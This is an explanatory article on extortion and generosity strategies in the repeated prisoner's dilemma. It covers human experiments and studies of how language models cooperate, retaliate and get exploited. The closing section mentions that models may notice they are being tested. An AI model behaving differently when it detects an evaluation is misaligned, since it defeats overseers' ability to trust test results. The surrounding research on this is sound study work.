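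As χ rises, X's best possible score approaches 13/3, but Y's falls towards 1, at which point Y has no reason to cooperate. With χ = 5, Press and Dyson simulated a partner that knew nothing about X's strategy and made small changes to its own play that raised its score. In every run, the partner ended up giving X the maximum score of 3.94 points, while scoring 1.59 itself.

### Refusing to give in

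The equation fixes the ratio of the gains but not their size, which still depends on Y. These are the long-run scores of the same extortioner against five partners:

| Partner's strategy | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 |

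Tit for tat equalizes the two players' scores, while the extortion strategy keeps the extortioner's gain at three times its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything. The tit-for-tat player therefore earns 0.91 points a round less than it would by giving in, and the extortioner earns 2.73 less.

Refusing extortion makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An extortioner that is watching its partner's moves may respond to a refusal by lowering χ. If it has fixed its strategy and is no longer watching, refusing only lowers the partner's score, so a player gains an advantage by convincing the other that it has stopped adapting.

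That player can equally well be the victim. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) found several classes of fixed strategy against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. They called these strategies "unbending", and the classes include generous strategies and win-stay, lose-shift. An extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own score against an unbending strategy ends up at χ = 1, an equal split. The table shows why this could work with generous tit for tat. The extortioner beats it easily but earns only 2.62, while it would earn 3 by playing tit for tat.

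Chen and Fu also show that whether extortion works depends on the payoffs. In the usual game, a lone defection gives the pair a total of 5 points and mutual defection gives them 2. With payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, a lone defection instead leaves the pair worse off than mutual defection does, and both players can average less than P. When they do, the equation multiplies the extortioner's loss instead of its gain, so the extortioner scores lower than its partner.

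### Extortioners in a population

Extortion also fares badly when it spreads. If two extortioners meet, each enforces a gain three times the other's, so both earn 1. A successful extortion strategy becomes more common, meets itself more often, and loses its income. The scores above show what this means in competition with generous tit for tat:

| | Against generous tit for tat | Against the extortioner |
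|---|---|---|
| **Generous tit for tat** | 3 | 1.54 |
| **Extortioner** | 2.62 | 1 |

The generous player scores less than the extortioner in every match between them, but against either type of opponent it earns more than an extortioner would. It therefore does better in a large population, whatever the mix of the two. This can fail in a small population, because players do not meet themselves. With only one player of each type, the extortioner wins 2.62 to 1.54. In a population of five, a lone extortioner already earns slightly less than its generous neighbours. Hilbe and colleagues derive a similar threshold for win-stay, lose-shift, which outscores extortioners once the population is larger than 1+χ.

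In simulations where players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. Constant defectors earn no more than extortioners when the two meet, so extortioners can drift into a population of defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners. Tit for tat can help cooperation start in the same way. When players could use any memory-one strategy, selection stopped favouring extortion in populations of more than about ten.

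Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies replace extortion as populations evolve. Like extortion strategies, generous ones enforce a fixed ratio, but it is between the amounts by which the two players' payoffs fall short of the reward for mutual cooperation. The generous player bears the larger shortfall. Stewart and Plotkin proved that such a strategy can resist replacement by any other if it is not too generous, which in a large population means that its shortfall is at most about twice its partner's. In simulations, populations of 100 players that began as extortioners became generous. With all memory-one strategies available, they spent over a hundred times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Only very small populations favoured extortioners.

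The argument against extortion assumes that extortioners have to play each other, but when two separate populations interact, such as buyers and sellers, extortioners in the same population do not. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living in them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the gains. Adapting slowly committed the hosts to their strategy, much as a single player can commit by choosing a strategy and no longer changing it. A company whose agents all run one fixed strategy against customers' agents that keep learning would be in the hosts' position.

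### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports the first experiment on the question. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. The strong extortion program had χ = 3, as in the worked example, but used a smaller divisor and so reacted more sharply. The mild one had χ = 1.5. Two generous programs mirrored these, with payoffs that fell short of R by 3 or 1.5 times as much as the student's. Against all four programs, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

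Each point was worth ten euro cents. The programs earned the following:

| Program | Points per round | Expected if the student always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| **Mild extortion** | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| **Mild generosity** | 2.35 | 3 |
| **Strong generosity** | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortionate programs outscored the students, as the mathematics guarantees, and the generous ones scored less than the students. But the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with a generous program and in only 34.2 per cent with an extortionate one. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those playing generous programs.

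Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this reluctance to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and over half the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Students may instead have needed more than 60 rounds to discover that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex, yet students learned to cooperate with them. That doesn't settle the question, because cooperation was easier to learn with the generous programs, which opened with cooperation and always returned it. The strong extortion program opened with defection and rewarded a first cooperative move only about half the time.

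*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations by having 256 students play against the two strong programs. The experiment varied whether the students knew they were playing a computer and whether they played 60 rounds or 500. When students did not know, generosity earned more, and its lead was larger in the long game. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they knew and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26. Students eventually cooperated with both programs about equally often, and in the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points, more than each player gets from mutual cooperation.

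People therefore give in to extortion if they have time to learn and believe there is no person to punish or persuade. This result matters for AI agents because they can play thousands of rounds and often know that their partner is a program. It also makes the 2014 experiment weaker evidence for generosity, since the students' resistance probably depended on believing that they were playing a person.

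### When people extort each other

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) tested whether people would choose to extort their partners, rather than being assigned that strategy as a program is. They paired 102 students for 49 rounds at the same ten cents a point. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus for earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In others, either player could win it, and a third group had no bonus.

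Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds and earned an average of 2.31 points a round. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35 per cent and earnings to about 1.9 points, while mutual defection nearly doubled, from 24 to about 45 per cent of rounds. In the pairs where only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the group without a bonus. Extortion was profitable only because of the €10 bonus, which was worth slightly more than an average player in the bonus groups earned from all 49 rounds.

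The evidence that these players used extortion in Press and Dyson's sense is weaker. Becks and Milinski first selected players who had out-earned their partners by 10 per cent and then checked whether their scores fitted the pattern, so the selection itself explains some of the fit. They acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion. The bonus's effect on cooperation does not depend on this classification. That effect suggests that an agent whose owner rewards it for beating its partner will press harder, and keep pressing even when this lowers its score in the game.

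Unequal power can make extortion pay without any bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player in each group replace another member. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while players who had the same power but did not extort earned 22.1. The partners could not discipline an extortioner as easily as the students in the symmetric game could, because the extortioner could replace them.

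Successful extortion also depends on what partners can observe. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a related game in which only the player in one of the two roles can earn more than they would from mutual cooperation. That player can do so by cooperating most of the time and defecting occasionally, as long as partners still find it worthwhile to cooperate. When partners saw only the player's last move, none of 27 players managed this. When partners saw how often the player had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 did, as did 17 of 29 in a version where players chose a fixed rate of cooperation in advance.

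This happens because a partner who sees only one defection cannot distinguish a player who defects a quarter of the time from one who defects far more often, and so cannot hold the player to any particular rate. A partner who sees the full record can enforce a limit, and can therefore safely tolerate some exploitation below it. Better information thus helped the extortioners in this game, although people usually expect it to protect cooperators.

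### Two extortioners that learn

Press and Dyson's extortioner does well against a partner that adapts. Modern AI agents adapt during a conversation or a game without any change to their parameters, so they could be extorted too. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed this with small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the match. They first trained an agent against randomly chosen memory-one strategies until it could work out a good reply to each within a single match of 100 rounds. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first.

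Next they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within a match and then across matches, because each agent's pressure made it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have ended up defecting against each other. Agents that spent half their training matches against other learners and half against random strategies also ended up cooperating.

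The experiment shows that extortion between learners can end in reciprocity, but the outcome depended on the training. When Weis and colleagues trained agents only against another learner, or told them at the start whom they were facing, the agents settled on mutual defection. The agents were also far simpler than language models, and cooperation emerged over many rounds of training, which two deployed agents meeting for the first time would not have had.

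### Language models against the same programs

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight language models against the extortionate and generous programs from the 2014 student experiment. Three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering: Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model was told to maximise its total score and played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four programs.

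Jung and colleagues measured adaptation in two ways. The first measure is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The second is its cooperation rate after a round of mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the program defected. The second score is close to 1 if the model cuts back sharply after being exploited, and negative if it cooperates more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

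| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| **DeepSeek** | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| **Gemma** | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| **Olmo** | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| **Llama** | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Llama most clearly kept cooperating with an exploiter. It cooperated more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Gemma treated both kinds of program almost alike and cooperated only slightly less when exploited. Olmo's cooperation rates also differed little between the two kinds, but that could happen if it cooperated with everyone or if it defected against everyone, so its scores alone do not show that it was easy to exploit.

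Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models tend towards "passive compliance" and reasoning models towards short-term calculation. This generalisation is tentative because they tested only two models of one kind and three of the other, and Olmo was closer to Gemma than to Qwen. Their evidence for short-term calculation in Qwen is better. In its written reasoning, Qwen assumed the partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that defecting earns 4p+1 and cooperating earns 3p, and chose to defect. This analysis is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the current move affects later ones.

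Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round might not give the highest total over the game. Qwen's difference between the two regimes rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It now cooperated steadily with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. Llama's difference barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10.

These scores do not rank the models by skill. All four programs reward steady cooperation, so the way to earn the most points is to cooperate with all of them until about the last round, which would give a score close to zero on the first measure. Qwen's 0.80 therefore means that it either gave up points when the terms were unfair or failed to detect that giving in would earn more. Llama did not maximize its points either, since it cooperated less with the partners that rewarded cooperation most.

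In another test, Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a group and instructed two of them to cooperate persistently and forgive occasional defections. Compared with a group without such members, the uninstructed copies of Qwen and DeepSeek cooperated more often, by 14 and 12 percentage points, while those of Llama and Gemma cooperated less often, by 12 and 9 points. This also suggests that Llama's cooperation with extortioners is not part of a general disposition to return kindness.

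On the first measure, the students of 2014 would have scored about 0.34, almost the same as DeepSeek. At least one small model therefore separated the two kinds of partner as strongly as people did, while Llama did the reverse. DeepSeek may have had different reasons from the students, however. The students played 60 rounds without knowing when the game would end, whereas the models' prompt specified exactly 30, which gives a reason to defect near the end that the students lacked. The student results also come from 60 different people, while 50 games by one model mostly measure the randomness in its answers. Both measures track cooperation rather than earnings, so they don't show whether extortion earned less than generosity against these models, as it had against the students.

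## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Playing a model against one fixed program shows how it responds to one kind of partner. To find out how well models do overall, researchers have entered them in tournaments like Axelrod's, where they meet reciprocators, defectors and each other.

### Who wins

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven such tournaments. Six started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. The models knew the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and they had to give a reason before each move. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, every strategy's number of copies grew or shrank with the square of its score relative to the average. The table gives the numbers in the last phase.

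| Models | Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI | Google | Most common classic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift: 6 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat: 3 |
| **GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian: 7 |
| **GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 2 | 3 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat: 4 each |
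| **GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 25% | 2 | 2 | All still at 2 |
| **GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 75% | 0 | 16 | Suspicious tit for tat: 8 |

The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is playing and chooses the best reply to the most likely one. Suspicious tit for tat is tit for tat that defects in the first round.

In the longer games, the models survived but did not win. The differences between the models in these games are too small to mean much, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and rounded the number of copies of each strategy to a whole number. A strategy with two copies generally keeps two unless it scores about 12 per cent above the average or 13 per cent below it, which helps explain why nothing changed in one of the tournaments.

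In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round, δ, was only 0.25, far below the 2/3 at which cooperation becomes a best reply to tit for tat. Gemini defected in 98 per cent of its moves. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent, never defected first, and was extinct by the third phase. Its stated reason for cooperating in one case was that this might build trust if the game went on, although the same explanation mentioned the 75 per cent chance of ending.

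Gemini won in the sense that it spread through the population, but its average score was almost the same as GPT-4o mini's, 2.21 points a round versus 2.17. This is probably because Gemini did well only while there were cooperators to exploit. By the end, all the remaining players opened with defection, so they earned about 1 point a round from each other, which is nearly the lowest joint payoff the game allows.

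Gemini's readiness to defect did not always help it in the longer games either. In the 10 per cent tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift, which can return to cooperation after a defection, but only 21.9 against grim trigger, which never does.

The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, the Bayesian program and a random player, with a 10 per cent chance of ending. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros also counted how often each player cooperated after each outcome of the previous round:

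| Last round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| **Bayesian** | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

All four models kept cooperating once cooperation was established, but they differed in how they responded to a defection. Claude forgave a lone defection nearly two times in three, about twice the limit of 1/3 beyond which generous tit for tat invites exploitation. It lost little by doing so, presumably because its partners, apart from the random player, rarely tried to exploit it. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often here as in the mixed field with the same chance of ending, where its rate was 0.16, so its response to a defection depended on more than the last round.

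These models were small and cheap even when they were new, and several generations have replaced them since. The tournaments are better evidence about the conditions that favor cooperation than about differences between companies' models. Cooperating first was viable when another round was likely and ruinous otherwise.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), a Microsoft team, had models play a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or beat the best classic strategies, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", but they do not name the models or publish a ranking by points. If a win means outscoring the partner, tit for tat cannot win a match, so having more wins than tit for tat is weak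 evidence of who would have won Axelrod's tournament.

Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when a partner changes strategy mid-match. When a cooperative partner began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered, although cooperating with a constant defector only loses points. According to their results table, the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch and ten human players needed 5.4, but their introduction describes the models as slower than people.

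The payoffs in the same table are hard to believe. Against partners with a fixed strategy, the model cooperated in 81.4 per cent of its moves and earned 4.25. If that is an average per round, it is impossible, because cooperating earns at most 3 and defecting at most 5, so the average could not exceed 3.37. Until someone repeats the experiment, the safest conclusion is only that models can compete with classic programs, which Payne and Alloui-Cros had already found.

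### Recovering a model's strategy

A tournament result depends on the field, for language models as much as for Axelrod's programs. Pal and colleagues got around this by asking models for their strategies directly. Their prompt called the two moves L and R and avoided any mention of prisoners, cooperation or defection. It gave the usual payoffs, described the previous round, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. The frequencies form a memory-one strategy, which Pal and colleagues could then analyse against any opponent:

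| Chance of cooperating | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | About 1 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o plays grim trigger. Claude plays Forgiver, a strategy that defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, and Gemini plays a more suspicious version of win-stay, lose-shift. Llama resembles generous tit for tat and forgives a defection with probability 0.26, just under that strategy's limit of 1/3.

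In an endless game, all five are partner strategies, so no opponent gains by deviating. With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain equilibria.

Forgiver fails by a narrow margin. Against a constant defector it cooperates, retaliates once, and then cooperates again because both have just defected. The defector therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so in a game that may end, the defector comes out ahead by 2/(1+δ) points over the whole match, or about one point in a long game. Few partners would change their behaviour for one point, but an agent that optimised hard enough would.

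Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, which they set at 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. A shorter expected game should make a player less tolerant of defection. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance of ending rose, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the four settings. Claude played Forgiver throughout. Llama played grim trigger throughout, and its strategy was an equilibrium even at 50 per cent, where δ is 1/2, the minimum needed to deter permanent defection.

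In another set of experiments, the payoffs were 10 for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10+x for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Raising x from 0 to 10 makes cooperation steadily harder to sustain. Claude played Forgiver until x reached 10, then switched to tit for tat. As x rose, Gemini and GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to versions of grim trigger, and GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to almost constant defection.

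With few exceptions, the strategies were partners only up to x = 5. For Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, this is because a constant defector alternates between payoffs of 10+x and x against them. The average, 5+x, exceeds the 10 from mutual cooperation once x is above 5. GPT-4o did better than the rest because it played grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection.

Pal and colleagues also had the five strategies play each other in fifteen tournaments, one for each version of the game without a competitive or cooperative instruction. Claude's strategy won twelve. Forgiver has an advantage against these opponents because they mostly cooperate but sometimes fall into mutual defection, for instance when Gemini opens with a defection. Forgiver tries cooperation again after one round of mutual defection, while GPT-4o's grim trigger never does. Against players that always defect,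 Forgiver would lose points every second round by trying to cooperate.

### Who opens, who retaliates and who forgives

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models scored similarly in coordination and competition games. In the ten cooperation games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

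A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or generation, but cooperation rates still varied widely among models from the same developer. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent of moves with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Size probably explains part of this fall, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of moves. A company that upgrades its agent's model could still find that the agent negotiates very differently with the same instructions.

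Affonso also measured how often the models cooperated right after a partner's cooperation and right after a defection:

| Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |
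| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most models that cooperate much at all start by cooperating. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so in at least 99 per cent of games and Gemini 3 Pro in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Nano almost never did, although Pal and colleagues found that the full-sized GPT-5 always did.

The cooperative models also retaliate promptly. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested never cooperated after a lone defection by the partner, and the four cooperative models in Affonso's table cooperated less than 5 per cent of the time after any defection. Current models that start by trusting therefore usually keep cooperating only if their partner does, which protects them from the simplest kinds of exploitation.

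These numbers cannot establish Affonso's description of the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" comparable to grim trigger. Tit for tat would also score zero in the second column, since it never cooperates right after a defection. A model that held a grudge would refuse to cooperate even after its partner had returned to cooperation, which would lower its score in the first column. Gemini 3 Flash scores only nine points below Claude Opus 4.6 in that column.

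Claude was very forgiving in the 2025 tournaments, but less so in the later studies. Claude Sonnet 4 always punished a lone defection, though it always cooperated after a round of mutual defection. Claude Opus 4.6 seems stricter still. It cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of defections, whereas a Forgiver facing a constant defector would cooperate in half the rounds. The studies tested different models in different ways. Pal and colleagues showed a model only the last round, whereas Affonso's models saw the whole match and could recognise a partner that always defected.

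The results for Llama 3.3 70B conflict. It was the most forgiving of the five models Pal and colleagues tested, and it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. But in Affonso's games it cooperated less often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, much as a smaller Llama model did in SODE. Affonso pooled several games, announced that they would last ten rounds, and ran the models at a setting that makes their answers more random. Any of these choices could have contributed to the conflict, but nobody has tested which did.

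Affonso's figures for nine of the largest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, also come from a single trial in each condition. These models played only against fixed programs, so the figures do not measure how the models treat each other.

The best evidence on how recent models respond to pressure comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against generous and extortionate programs. The models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and 17.7 per cent with the extortionate ones. This gap of about 74 percentage points is more than twice the gap for the students who faced such programs in 2014. These models clearly do not submit to extortion, but, as with the students, this does not mean that they maximised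 their points.

Before each match, de Melo and colleagues also told the model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The models cooperated in 61.9 per cent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and in 41.5 per cent with those described as competitive, though both groups played the same strategies. A false reputation could win an agent some undeserved trust, but the partner's moves had a much larger effect.

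### Sensitivity to wording and units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. The conditions for cooperation derived earlier, such as δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), contain only ratios of differences, so the multiplier cancels. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scaling the payoffs changes how language models play. Five models each played copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games, with penalties to minimise instead of points to collect. The largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Each agent's prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

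The first two columns below give a model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two give its cooperation rate under the cooperative line minus its rate under the selfish line, in percentage points.

| | Lowest | Highest | Effect of the line, no penalty above 1 | Effect of the line, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
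| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Changing the units affected every model's behavior. Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating, and most of the large changes came at the smallest penalties. Oddly, persona lines instructing the models to be selfish made all five cooperate more when no penalty was above 1, and made Qwen and Grok cooperate more at every scale.

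Han and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is that the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police and so betrays a partner. That could explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed direction as the numbers grew.

Results also varied with the language of the prompt, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, so the task was partly different and the comparison between languages is less reliable.

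Most of the games fitted none of four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Descriptions such as "Claude plays Forgiver" are therefore best read as summaries of behaviour under one prompt. Within a single study, by Pal and colleagues, Llama switched from something like generous tit for tat to grim trigger when the prompt gave a chance of the game ending, even a 1 per cent chance.

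Adding one sentence to the prompt can affect cooperation more than changing the model. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Following that instruction does not require beating the other player, and when both agents defect, each earns fewer points than if both had cooperated. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments also had the goal of maximising their total score, yet they mostly cooperated in the longer games. This may be because they had to reason before moving, whereas Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer.

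Kind instructions can instead make a model easy to exploit. The instruction "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" made Claude and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally, so a partner could have exploited them in every round. Instructions to consider fairness or the other agent's welfare were safer because they generally left the models with strategies close to Forgiver.

Models can also recognise the familiar game and miss a change in its rules. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with altered prison terms, in which mutual cooperation brought each player three years and mutual defection brought one. Defecting was therefore better for the pair as well as for each player individually. GPT-4o still cooperated in the first round 65 per cent of the time when it reasoned before choosing, and 30 per cent when it did not. Mistral-Nemo, a small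 open model, cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time either way.

Newer models seem less prone to this mistake. De Melo and colleagues used a "harmony game", which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. The older models they tested cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. For a model already inclined to cooperate, the altered prison terms would be a harder test, because the model would have to go against that inclination.

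### The last round

When a match has a known end, models differ most in the final round. Pal and colleagues found that only GPT-5 defected in that round, but several newer models now do too. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round against generous partners, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners that had a good reputation. Among partners with a bad reputation, it cooperated more with those that had shown friendly facial expressions.

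Affonso reports a lower last-round cooperation rate for Claude, about 57 per cent for Opus 4.6. The two results are compatible because Affonso's average includes games against programs that had defected against Claude throughout. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking the model, before the last move, which choice would earn it more points.

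Defection in the last round alone does limited damage. Over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 points each. If one defects in the last round, it earns 32 and its partner 27, and if both do, each earns 28. The greater danger is backward induction, in which agents that expect defection in the last round also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. The recent models have defected in the last round, but none of these studies shows them extending the reasoning to the round before. Hiding the number of rounds, as Axelrod did in his second tournament, removes the problem.

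### When similar agents defect together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a failure that is much less likely among human players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no numbers for this game, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much the agents lost.

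The proposed explanation is that copies of a model behave alike when their instructions and circumstances are alike. In a separate experiment, 30 agents started building a game together at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. An agent that defects earns 5 if its partner is still cooperating. But a partner running the same model on nearly the same prompt is likely to defect in the same round, and then both get 1. Communication may make this worse by giving the agents more shared context.

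How much agents lose from a joint defection depends mostly on what they do next. Two tit-for-tat players that defect in the same round will copy each other's defection until the match ends, and two grim-trigger players will also keep defecting. Two agents playing Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the next round and lose only 4 points in total. For a group of similar agents, the most important number in each row of Pal and colleagues' table may therefore be the last one, the chance of cooperating after both have defected. It was 1 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0 for GPT-4o.

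### Are more prisoner's dilemma tests worth running?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, has published an essay, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, arguing that more such tests are unlikely to help. According to the essay, toy experiments with current models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple for their results to apply to complex situations, and models respond to framing that should make no difference. Models have probably also read about these games in training, and may notice that they are being tested. A model that cooperates may also just be bad at pursuing its goal, so its cooperation could be falsely reassuring.

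The November 2025 essay recommends instead studying separate properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps commitments or how easily others can exploit it, and then working out how each property affects what happens when agents interact.

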